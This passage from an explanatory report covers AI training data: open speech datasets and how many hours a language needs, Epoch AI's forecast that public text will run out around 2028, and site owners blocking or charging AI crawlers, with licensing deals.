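| People's Speech (2021) | 30,840 | nearly all English | subtitles, aligned by software |
| Common Voice (December 2025) | 38,932 | 289 | sentences that volunteers read aloud |
| EuroSpeech (2025) | 61,000 | 22 | parliamentary records, aligned |
| WorldSpeech (2026) | 64,970 | 76 | public records and broadcasts, aligned |
| Unsupervised People's Speech | 821,412 | 89 | none |
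| YODAS v3 (2026) | 1.1 million | 147 | 96% automatic |

Chen and colleagues estimated that nearly all open speech sets together held a little over a million hours in late 2024, and about 2 million after the release of the Unsupervised People's Speech. YODAS v3 brings the total to roughly 3 million, while private sets hold more than 10 million. Open data is therefore within a factor of about four of private data in raw audio, but not in human transcripts. Only 3.7% of YODAS v3, about 41,000 hours, has subtitles made by people. The share was 20% in the previous version, and Chen and colleagues suspect that people make fewer subtitles now that YouTube's automatic ones are good.

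They trained recognisers on small parts of the set, starting from an existing model, and tested them in seven languages. Word error rates ran from 11.1% for Portuguese to 20.6% for Vietnamese, with English at about 15%. For Japanese they measured the character error rate instead, which was 27.7%. Dropping the clips with the most doubtful transcripts made the results worse in every language except English, which suggests that the automatic subtitles are usable without filtering. But all seven languages are widely spoken, and YouTube's recogniser has had plenty of data to train on in each, so the finding may not hold for less common languages.

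The language counts may also be unreliable. YODAS v3 has about 25,000 hours labelled as Welsh, a language with fewer than a million speakers, and only 17,000 labelled as English. Chen and colleagues used YouTube's language setting for each video because checking the audio would have cost too much. Whisper's developers found a similar problem in 9,000 hours of speech labelled as Welsh for translation into English, most of which was actually in English.

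### How many hours a language needs

Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, measured this for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. They fine-tuned Whisper's large model, meaning that they continued its training on a small set of new examples. Without fine-tuning, it got 44% of words wrong. One hour of Kinyarwanda did not help, but 50 hours brought the error rate down to 12.5%, 200 hours to 9.8% and 1,400 hours to 7.1%. They judged that with 50 hours of training data, a person could correct the output instead of typing from scratch.

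*WorldSpeech* (Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar curve in eleven other languages, with the steepest gains in the first 200 hours and small gains after 500. So 50 to 200 hours is a sensible target under some conditions. Those hours come on top of the enormous private collection Whisper was trained on. The Kinyarwanda recordings were also clean, with one speaker at a time, and the test clips resembled the training clips. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) warns that errors rise sharply when recordings come from a different setting than the training data.

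Bad transcripts can also reduce the benefit of more hours of speech. Akera and colleagues trained Whisper on 270 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, and still got an average error rate of 30%. Among the clips where Whisper got at least 40% of the words wrong, 39% had noisy or unclear reference transcripts, and about half had no identifiable cause for the errors.

### Where the hours come from

Mozilla's Common Voice is the best-known attempt to record speech for every language. Volunteers read sentences aloud and check each other's clips. The data set passed 20,000 hours in April 2022, according to Mozilla's *Common Voice dataset tops 20,000 hours* (2022), and reached 38,932 hours in 289 languages in December 2025, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025). Volunteers had validated two-thirds of that total. The data set grew by about 5,200 hours a year between those dates, an average of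 18 hours per language, though the growth was uneven across languages and over time. The last quarter of 2025 added 3,000 hours, while Mozilla's *Release live* note for version 26.0, in 2026, lists 598. In the version that Asonitis and colleagues examined, 45 of 134 languages had at least 50 hours.

Paid fieldwork can collect many hours of speech in a few languages or a few hours in many. African Next Voices, a university-led project with money from the Gates Foundation, has contributed 7,200 hours in 13 languages, about 550 hours each. In Ghana, researchers used a mobile app to collect 5,000 hours in five languages, according to *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (2025). Meta paid for 3,350 hours in 348 languages, fewer than ten hours each. These projects matter because there was so little speech data to start with. Of the 22 African data sets listed in *Automatic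 Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025), ten had less than 25 hours in total.

Meta planned to record ten native speakers per language for an hour each, answering questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. Keren and colleagues describe several problems that slowed the work. Some speakers were not comfortable writing their language, or had no device that could type it, so others took notes by hand and typed them up later. Spelling varied between transcripts. A second contractor checked samples from 206 languages and found that 20 had the wrong language code.

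Parliaments are a far cheaper source, since many publish both recordings and a written record. *EuroSpeech* (2025) used these to increase the largest open data set for Lithuanian from 25 hours to 2,681, and for Slovak from 61 to 2,554. The method works less well outside Europe, where Asonitis and colleagues found that many governments publish no transcripts, restrict access or take recordings down. Only 12% of WorldSpeech comes from Africa, South Asia, Central Asia and the Pacific.

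Forced alignment has a second weakness, which is that its first step needs a recogniser that already works at least partly in the language. In Burmese, Khmer and Lao, the recogniser's draft was so poor that most of it matched nothing in the human transcript, although the right passage was there. Asonitis and colleagues fine-tuned the recogniser on the few clips that did match and ran the alignment again, a method similar to the labelling loops used for images. The second pass tripled the amount of usable Burmese speech and increased Lao by 179% and Khmer by 150%. A third pass added only about 4% on average.

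The resulting data reduced the word error rate in Khmer from 158% to 19% (the rate can exceed 100% when a model invents words) and in Hausa from 136% to 35%. The rate was still 76% in Lao and near 80% in Punjabi.

### Languages still out of reach

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which Keren and colleagues released in November 2025, has the widest coverage so far, with more than 1,600 languages, 500 of them new to speech recognition. They trained it on 4.3 million hours of unlabelled speech and, by their total, 121,000 hours of transcribed speech, though the parts they list for the transcribed speech add up to 178,000. In a test on 81 languages that Whisper also covers, it got 5.6% of characters wrong, compared with 22.6% for Whisper's latest large model.

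The model's accuracy depends on how much transcribed speech is available for a language. The 249 languages with more than 50 hours averaged 3.1% character errors, and the 546 with under ten hours averaged 18%. The share of words with errors can be much higher. In the Kinyarwanda experiment, a model with 17% of characters wrong had 48% of words wrong. The low averages also partly reflect easy recordings, since for over a thousand languages much of the data is religious text read clearly by a handful of people. In one of Meta's comparisons, the same model made 2.9% character errors on those readings and 20.3% on spontaneous speech from the company's own fieldwork, though the two sets cover different languages.

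For languages missing from the model's training data, Meta supplies examples when the model is used. Given ten transcribed clips, a special version had a character error rate of 14.4% on 32 languages that Meta had held back from training, compared with 26.3% for the best ordinary model.

Bringing the 546 weakest languages up to 50 hours each would take at least 22,000 more hours, about four years of Common Voice's recent output if volunteers recorded nothing else. More than 5,000 other languages are not covered. About 150 of those are sign languages, and Meta also left out languages without an established writing system, which have no standard way to be transcribed. Recording 50 hours for each of the 5,000 would add 250,000 hours and take nearly half a century at the same rate. Transcription at $50 an hour would cost $12.5 million, less than the bill for hand-labelling Whisper's data. But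 that price is for English, and in some of the languages Meta tried, its contractors could not find ten speakers in time.

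## Public text: the forecast that models will use it all by about 2028

The builders of image and speech data sets had plenty of raw material but too few labels. Pre-training needs no labels, so it is limited by the amount of text people have written and published. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that amount for Epoch AI and forecast when models would use it all. They first expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, but in 2024 they revised the date to about 2028.

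Villalobos and colleagues use "running out" to mean the point at which a single training run would need as much public text as exists, since training does not use text up and any number of companies can train on the same page. To find when that would happen, they forecast the data stock, meaning all the public text that people have written, and the size of the data set behind the largest training runs, and looked for the year in which the two would be equal.

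### How much text there is

Nobody has a full list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index, the set of pages that the search engine can return. They put it at 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. For the length of a page they used Common Crawl, the web archive from which LAION took its image links. An average page there has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, not counting code and layout, and a token takes up about four bytes. That gives

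250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their published estimate is 510 trillion tokens. It is higher because they treated each quantity as a range, drew values from the ranges many times and took the median result. The ranges extend further above their central values than below them. Google's index, for instance, might be nearly five times larger than 250 billion pages but is unlikely to be more than 2.5 times smaller. The 95% range runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, a factor of 16, and most of that uncertainty comes from the page count.

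As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the stock from the number of people online. Using statistics from the big platforms, they estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They assumed that each person writes about the same amount every year, scaled this figure by the number of users in each year, and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes posts and messages that search engines cannot index, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web. Common Crawl, which holds only part of the indexed web, gives a lower bound.

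| Raw stock | Trillion tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images on the web | 300 | – |
| Video on the web | 1,350 | – |

The growth of the stock is harder to estimate than its size. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people publish new pages every day. Between 2% and 16% of pages disappear each year, so new ones may be replacing them at a rate of around 10%. But the number of internet users grows by only 2% to 4% a year, and users of Twitter and Wikipedia were not writing more per person. Villalobos and colleagues estimated growth of 0 to 10% a year.

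### How much of it is usable

Much of the web is poor training material. A group led by Guilherme Penedo filtered Common Crawl down to 5 trillion tokens, and models trained on that text did better than models trained on hand-picked collections. Another group, led by Max Marion, got its best results after keeping just 10% of a Common Crawl sample. Based on results like these, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without much harm to the model.

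They then adjusted for repetition. A model can read the same text several times and still learn from it, though less each time, and experiments suggested that repeated passes could be worth 3 to 15 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues capped this at 5, because getting to 15 would take a very wasteful training run. With middle values of 20% for quality and 4 for repetition, the effective stock is

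510 trillion × 20% × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The 2024 paper uses this figure, while Epoch AI's summary of it gives a rounder "on the order of 300 trillion" tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The difference hardly matters, because data sets would grow from 300 to 400 trillion tokens in about four months at the rate given below.

The adjustment for repetition matters much more, because only about 100 trillion tokens of the effective stock are distinct, good-quality text. The rest is the same text counted again for repeated training. A developer who trained on each text only once would run out about a year and a half sooner. The estimate also counts every indexed page as available, even if its owner doesn't let AI companies copy it.

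### How fast data sets grow

To estimate demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the data-set sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The sizes grew 2.4-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.0). The largest sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI and Google had not published data-set sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but the compute-optimal formula suggests about 13 trillion tokens for training runs of that size.

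Continuing this line indefinitely is unrealistic, because bigger data sets need more compute, and chips, electricity and money all limit compute. So they made a second projection by putting a forecast of training compute into the same formula. It closely follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows down. Their final forecast gives the two projections equal weight. For any given size, they averaged the two probabilities that data sets would still be smaller than that size.

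The historical half is easy to redo. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, the number of years until data sets reach the stock is

log(300 ÷ 10) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 3.9 years

This calculation puts the date when models will have used all public text at the end of 2027, or early 2028 if the stock is 400 trillion tokens. The full model gives a median of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. At that point the largest training run would use about 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4.

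| Assumption | Years from 2024 until the stock is used |
|---|---|
| Stock of 300 trillion, growth of 2.4-fold | 3.9 |
| Stock of 100 trillion | 2.6 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion | 5.3 |
| Growth of 1.9-fold | 5.3 |
| Growth of 3.0-fold | 3.1 |
| Starting from 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 | 3.4 |

A tenfold error in the estimated stock of public text would move the forecast date by less than three years, so the forecast is fairly robust even though nobody knows the size of the web to within a factor of ten. Demand doubles every nine and a half months and the stock grows slightly in the meantime, so finding twice as much text would delay the date by about ten months. The forecast is more sensitive to its assumption that developers will keep wanting 2.4 times as much text every year.

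Villalobos and colleagues also considered paying people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for a year, would produce 70 trillion words, or almost 90 trillion tokens, and earn hundreds of billions of dollars. If every word were good enough to train on and models were trained on it all four times, the effective stock would roughly double, and models would take another ten months to use it up.

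Overtraining would make the text run out sooner. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule prescribes, training with the same compute takes about 2.2 (√5) times as much text, or nearly a year's growth in text use. The stock then runs out in 2027, at about 6 × 10^27 operations. In Epoch AI's simple model of developers' costs and revenues, overtraining by as much as 100 times could be profitable. At 100 times, the same compute would take ten times as much text, and the stock would have run out by 2025.

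### Why the date moved by four years

In 2022 Epoch AI estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, counting a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers. Penedo's group then showed that models trained on well-filtered web text could do better than those trained on curated material. Web text is far more plentiful, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Counting repeated training passes over the same text raised the effective stock by another two to five times.

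Together the two changes multiply the estimated stock by 10 to 25. Demand takes 2.6 to 3.7 years to grow that much, which accounts for most of the forecast's move from 2024 to 2028. The estimate rose because the researchers changed their view of which text a developer could use. It therefore depends partly on technique, and better filters or better ways of repeating text in training could move the date again.

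The 2022 forecast was right under its own definition of high-quality text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the total of 10 trillion that Epoch AI had called high-quality. Developers got past the limit by using text that Epoch AI had left out.

### Pictures, video and private messages

To compare images and video with text, Epoch AI assumed that one image, or one second of video, equals about 30 tokens. The 300 trillion tokens of images therefore represent 10 trillion images, and the 1,350 trillion tokens of video represent 45 trillion seconds, or 1.4 million years.

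Adding images and video to the raw indexed web would make the stock about four times larger, which would delay its exhaustion by around 20 months if data use grows 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that they would not prevent a shortage. But the estimate depends heavily on how many tokens each image or video is counted as. Counting 300 tokens per picture would make the stock of image tokens ten times larger without any new photographs. It is also unclear how much a language model learns about writing or reasoning from video, which a token count does not measure.

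Private text is the largest unused source. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and messaging apps such as WhatsApp about the same. Adding the open web brings the total to roughly 3,000 trillion, which they estimated would delay the date when models run out of text by a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use much of the private text. Training on private messages would be a grave violation of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social-media posts are also worse training text than web pages on average, and competing companies hold the data, so no single training run could use it all.

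There are larger stores of data outside language. Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast of 2 to 40 million terabytes of new genomic data a year by 2025. It is unclear whether training on genomes would improve a general language model, and they did not include such data in the stock.

### What developers have disclosed since

The forecast is now two years old, and its trend line can be compared with the data sets that developers have reported.

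| Year | Trend from 2024, trillion tokens | Reported example, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 15.6 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| 2025 | 24 | 36 (Qwen3) |
| 2026 | 58 | 33 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| 2027 | 138 | |
| 2028 | 332 | |

The examples were above the trend in 2024 and 2025 and well below it in 2026. Epoch AI has elsewhere estimated 3.7-fold yearly growth, which fits even worse because it would imply about 137 trillion tokens in 2026.

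DeepSeek is the most useful case because it has published figures for two generations. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. About a year and a half later, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained a small model on 32 trillion and a large one on 33 trillion. At that growth rate, about 1.7-fold a year, DeepSeek would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2030. But two data points from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and a count of training tokens can include text used more than once.

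The two V4 models also support the earlier suspicion that developers use one big data set for every model they train. The large model has 49 billion active parameters and the small one 13 billion, yet they were trained on almost the same amount of text. By the bookkeeping rule, the large model's pre-training took about 10^25 operations, for which the compute-optimal amount of text is less than 6 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal run on 33 trillion tokens would need more than 30 times as much compute. So DeepSeek's demand for more text did not come from having more compute, which is the source that half of Epoch AI's forecast assumes.

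Smaller open models use less training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists the amounts for two models whose makers publish nearly everything. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 8 trillion tokens, plus 3.2 trillion in later stages, and the Allen Institute for AI trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on about 6 trillion.

One source of new text is code. For its GLM-5 model, the Chinese company Z.ai took fresh copies of the main code-hosting sites and gathered more web pages containing code. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that this added 28% more unique tokens of code, a small gain next to a trend of 2.4-fold growth a year. Z.ai also trained a classifier to find pages with rare knowledge among web text that its ordinary filters rated medium to low. This is consistent with Z.ai having already used the obvious pages, although a developer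 with plenty of text might do the same to improve quality.

If 10% to 40% of Common Crawl is usable, it contains 13 to 52 trillion tokens of good text. The largest data sets in the table, at 33 and 36 trillion tokens, are already in that range. The overlap proves little, because developers also use code, books and other material. But a developer who relies mostly on Common Crawl would now have used most of its good text, and would have to crawl more of the web, repeat text or accept lower-quality text to build larger data sets.

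The companies with the strongest models are missing from the table. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose data-set sizes for several of their most compute-intensive systems. It puts the training data of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens but notes that the recent data is incomplete. Growth could therefore look slower in 2026 because the companies that still publish are mostly Chinese developers and non-profits with less money than the American leaders. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether the trend holds there.

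### Kaplan's compute figures

In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, one of those laboratories, had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 scaling-law study whose advice Chinchilla overturned. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that the figure is far below what outsiders had assumed.

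By the compute-optimal formula, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, less than a third of what the trend implies for 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, has said the operation count includes post-training. If so, the pre-training runs would have needed even fewer tokens.

This compute figure does not show that Anthropic is far from running out of text, because the amount of text a model can be trained on with a given amount of compute depends on the model's size, and Anthropic has not published the size of its models. DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens with about a tenth of that compute. A model with as few active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be trained on 340 trillion tokens within 10^26 operations, which is more than Epoch AI's entire effective stock.

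The word "most" also allows exceptions. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the wording is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Other companies may differ too, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes McCandlish as believing that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors.

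Kaplan's figure counts against the compute-based half of the forecast, which predicts that the largest training runs will reach 5 × 10^28 operations in 2028. A developer at 10^26 in 2026 that increased its compute fivefold every year would reach that level in 2030. Starting from Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025, the same growth rate would reach it in 2028. The most useful thing an outsider could find out about the demand for text is probably which of these starting points is typical of the leading laboratories.

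Kaplan attributed the low numbers to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Better methods would also reduce the demand for text. But a shortage of good text would give a developer a reason to stop making its runs larger and look for better methods, so the compute figure is consistent with both explanations.

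### "Peak data" and the replies

Worries about a data shortage predate the forecast's revision. In 2023, according to Villalobos and colleagues, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall progress in scaling. In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. Stanford HAI reports that other leading researchers have publicly claimed that the pool of high-quality human text is exhausted.

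Whether developers have reached "peak data" depends on what counts as high-quality. Under Epoch AI's 2022 definition, they had passed the peak by 2024, when Llama 3's data set exceeded the 10 trillion tokens of the best material. Under the 2024 definition, there are about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, and the largest data sets in the table contain about a third of that. "Peak data" is therefore a fair description for books, papers and the best web pages, but exaggerated for the whole web.

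There is now good evidence that pre-training still works, although many people took the phrase to mean that it had stopped working. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text before any post-training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, measures this by log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling law. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives the correct token a 50% chance scores 0.69 on it, and one that gives it 5% scores 3.0, so lower is better.

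Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. This means the probability the models assigned to the typical correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterwards. Radar Digital reports that METR's range for the speed-up is four to ten times, and adds that general measures of capability did not show a matching speed-up.

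Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the record to confirm his argument from the year before that pre-training was still improving but had become boring next to reinforcement learning. He is right at least that pre-training was still improving, because a laboratory whose pre-training had stalled could not produce that curve.

The curve is little evidence about public text, however, because OpenAI tested the models on its own code, which is very different from the general web. Raschka suggests that some of the remaining gains will come from deciding how much code to put into the training mix, and a developer can make a model better at predicting code by training it on more code. OpenAI may have added public, private or machine-written data, or it may have added no data and used better methods or more compute. Raschka said he would like to see the same chart plotted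 against training compute, and a chart against the number of tokens would be just as useful.

### If the text stopped growing

If the forecast is right and the largest data set stops growing at 300 trillion tokens, developers could still make their models larger, which Epoch AI calls undertraining. This would reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited model size, but not the part that comes from limited text. By the fitted scaling law, the first part is about 0.82 times the second at the compute-optimal point (0.28 ÷ 0.34, the ratio of the two exponents). An infinitely large model would remove the first part, cutting the avoidable loss by 45% (0.82 ÷ 1.82).

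A developer with unlimited text would need about 50 times the compute to get the same 45% reduction. Epoch AI similarly estimates that undertraining is worth at most about a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 50- to 100-fold increase is equivalent to two and a half to three years of progress. In practice a developer would gain less, because nobody can train an infinitely large model and very large models are expensive to run.

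Better training methods would make the available text last longer. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. Because the text a compute-optimal model needs scales with the square root of compute, it would need about 1.6 times less text each year to reach the same performance, which would offset roughly half of the growth in demand. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3-fold to 6-fold a year, and nobody knows how much of the gain comes from using data better.

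Post-training needs no new web text, and its effect is large. Faisal reports Kaplan's comparison of models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than all three OpenAI models, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

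The test settings differed between models, so small gaps mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. Kaplan attributes it to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a computer or a person grades the results. A developer that had run out of new text could keep improving its models this way for some time if it had enough tasks for them.

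## Access to the web: blocked crawlers, licences and machine-written pages

Epoch AI's forecast counts every page in Google's index as available for training. But some site owners now refuse to let AI companies copy their pages, and AI models generate a growing share of new pages. Both leave developers with less human text than the forecast assumes, and the refusals hurt some developers far more than others.

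### How a site refuses

Companies collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically and save copies. A site's owner can give crawlers instructions in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site. The file lists crawlers by name with the parts of the site each should stay out of, and an asterisk stands for every crawler not named. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* that the large AI companies now use separate crawlers for separate jobs. An owner can therefore turn away GPTBot, which collects OpenAI's training text, and still admit OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers.

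The robots.txt format dates from the mid-1990s and cannot block a crawler. The internet standard that defines it states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

Terms of service are a site's legal conditions, written in ordinary prose. They can forbid specific uses, such as building a competing product, but most crawlers ignore them. An owner who wants to enforce them may have to go to court.

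### The 2024 audit

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, measured how much training text these refusals cover. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied websites in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open text collections made from Common Crawl. They took the roughly 4,000 websites that supply the most tokens to the three collections, plus 10,000 chosen at random from the 10 million that appear in all three. They used the Internet Archive's old copies of web pages to read each site's robots.txt and terms month by month from 2016 to April 2024.

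A token counted as restricted if its site completely barred at least one of the crawlers run by five AI companies, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

| Share of tokens restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All three collections | about 1% | 5% to 7% |
| The most-used sites | under 3% | 20% to 33% |
| News sites among the most-used | 3% | nearly 45% |

In C4 alone, sites had blocked crawlers from 5% of all tokens by 2024, and from 28% of tokens from the most-used sites. Most of the increase came after OpenAI and Google announced the names of their training crawlers in 2023, which let site owners block them by name. Terms of service restricted crawling or AI use for far more of C4, about 45%. That estimate is rough, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, because it uses a sample of 2,000 small sites to represent millions.

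The definition of "restricted" makes the loss look larger than it was for any single company. On C4's most-used sites, owners barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic's and Common Crawl's from 13.3%, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta's from 4.1%. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many owners did not know the names of the smaller companies' crawlers. About 4.5% of sites barred crawlers called "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic said it did not run, but did not bar the company's real crawler.

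Blocking has a small effect on the quantity of text. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, losing 5% to 7% of the stock brings forward Epoch AI's projected date for running out of text by about a month at most, and losing 45% brings it forward by about eight months. Quality suffers more, because the sites that refuse access are disproportionately news sites and forums, while most of those that remain open belong to organisations, shops and bloggers.

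Blocking a crawler also affects only its later visits. Companies that copied a site before 2023 still have the old pages, so a block mainly stops new companies from copying the site and earlier ones from collecting its newer text.

### Who blocks crawlers now

Later counts used different sites and definitions, so they cannot be added to the audit's curve, but they show the same kinds of sites blocking crawlers. Thunderbit (2026), which sells scraping software, read the robots.txt files of 7,248 of the world's 10,000 most popular sites and found that 20.3% blocked at least one AI crawler. Among news sites the share was 47%, with 88% in Germany, 80% in France and none in Russia. Thunderbit attributes the differences mainly to the law, which is plausible because EU copyright rules allow commercial text mining unless the owner opts out in a machine-readable form.

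Few young software companies block AI training crawlers. Mehri and colleagues, who sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, checked the crawler rules of 569 start-ups in October 2026. Only 3.2% blocked a training crawler, and 82% did not mention any AI crawler. Such companies publish mostly marketing and documentation, which they want as many people and AI systems as possible to read.

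*State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, another scraping company, gives a much higher figure, with 12.7% of top sites barring AI crawlers by name and a further 27.2% barring all bots. The second figure is hard to believe as a count of complete bans, because a site that shuts out every crawler also disappears from Google. Thunderbit's figures imply that only about 3% of top sites block AI crawlers through a general rule. Zyte may have counted sites that close only some of their pages to bots.

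### Blocking by default and charging for access

Cloudflare sits between visitors and more than 20% of websites, so it can enforce a site's refusal by blocking a crawler before it reaches the page. On July 1, 2025, it announced that it was changing its default to block AI crawlers unless they paid. It argued that the old exchange, in which search engines copied pages and sent visitors in return, no longer worked. *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*, a summary of the company's figures for June 2025, reports that Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000.

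On the same day, Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, which sysdesign-wiki's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes. A site's owner sets one price per request for the whole site and chooses whether each crawler gets in free, pays or is blocked. A crawler that has to pay receives code 402, "Payment Required", which has been part of HTTP for decades but which sites had hardly used. Crawlers identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, so that others cannot impersonate them.

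A year later Cloudflare was moving away from this pricing. Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter* that a company might crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is now experimenting with "pay per use", in which small search companies such as Ceramic.ai pay when a page appears in their results. That may be fairer for search, but it does not set a price for training, where nobody can easily count how often a model has used a page.

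The hardest case was crawlers that gather pages for both search and AI, such as Google's main crawler, Googlebot, because few site owners can do without appearing in Google's results. In July 2026 Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from September 15 Cloudflare would block such crawlers on any site whose owner had refused training. On new sites, Cloudflare would also block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements.

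Cloudflare dropped its plan to block Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). It instead offers site owners a setting that refuses training but keeps the site in search, under an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft (Cloudflare, 2026, *Have it both ways*). Google and Apple already honour the opt-out, and Microsoft plans to do so for Bing from early 2027 (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*). Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare sites block AI training, while under 1% block search.

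### Do crawlers obey?

The most regular evidence comes from TollBit, a company that helps publishers detect AI bots and charge them. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 went against robots.txt, about four times the earlier share. Digiday reported that the share had risen to 30% by the fourth quarter. A different TollBit measure, the share of AI page fetchers that reached forbidden pages on European sites, was about 15% in the first half of 2026.

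TollBit profits if publishers worry about bots, and its figures are weaker evidence about training than they seem. A page fetcher loads a single page because somebody has asked a chatbot about it. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request. Perplexity takes the same view, while Anthropic states that all its bots respect the file. TollBit counts every such visit as a violation, whatever the company's policy.

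These figures don't show that GPTBot or other declared training crawlers commonly ignore robots.txt. The main reason for doubt is Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, which reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. Bots that disguise themselves as human visitors leave a bigger gap in the evidence, because TollBit can only count the ones it recognises.

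Site owners can also lose traffic when crawlers obey their blocks. News publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton described by PPC Land. The drop appeared in records of people's browsing, so it was not just a loss of bot visits.

### Licences

Developers can also pay for text. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly known data deals. Only 16 had a public price, and those added up to $677.3 million. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed to a deal worth about $250 million over five years, and Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. More deals have followed. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements between publishers and AI platforms in the past year, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

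Few buyers can afford such prices. OpenAI accounts for 24 of the 73 deals, Google for six and Perplexity for three. Sellers need to be large too, because no AI company will negotiate with millions of bloggers one at a time. Very little of the money reaches the writers. Only six deals mention sharing revenue with them, and the only payment Jia and colleagues could find was $2,500.

### Books and the courts

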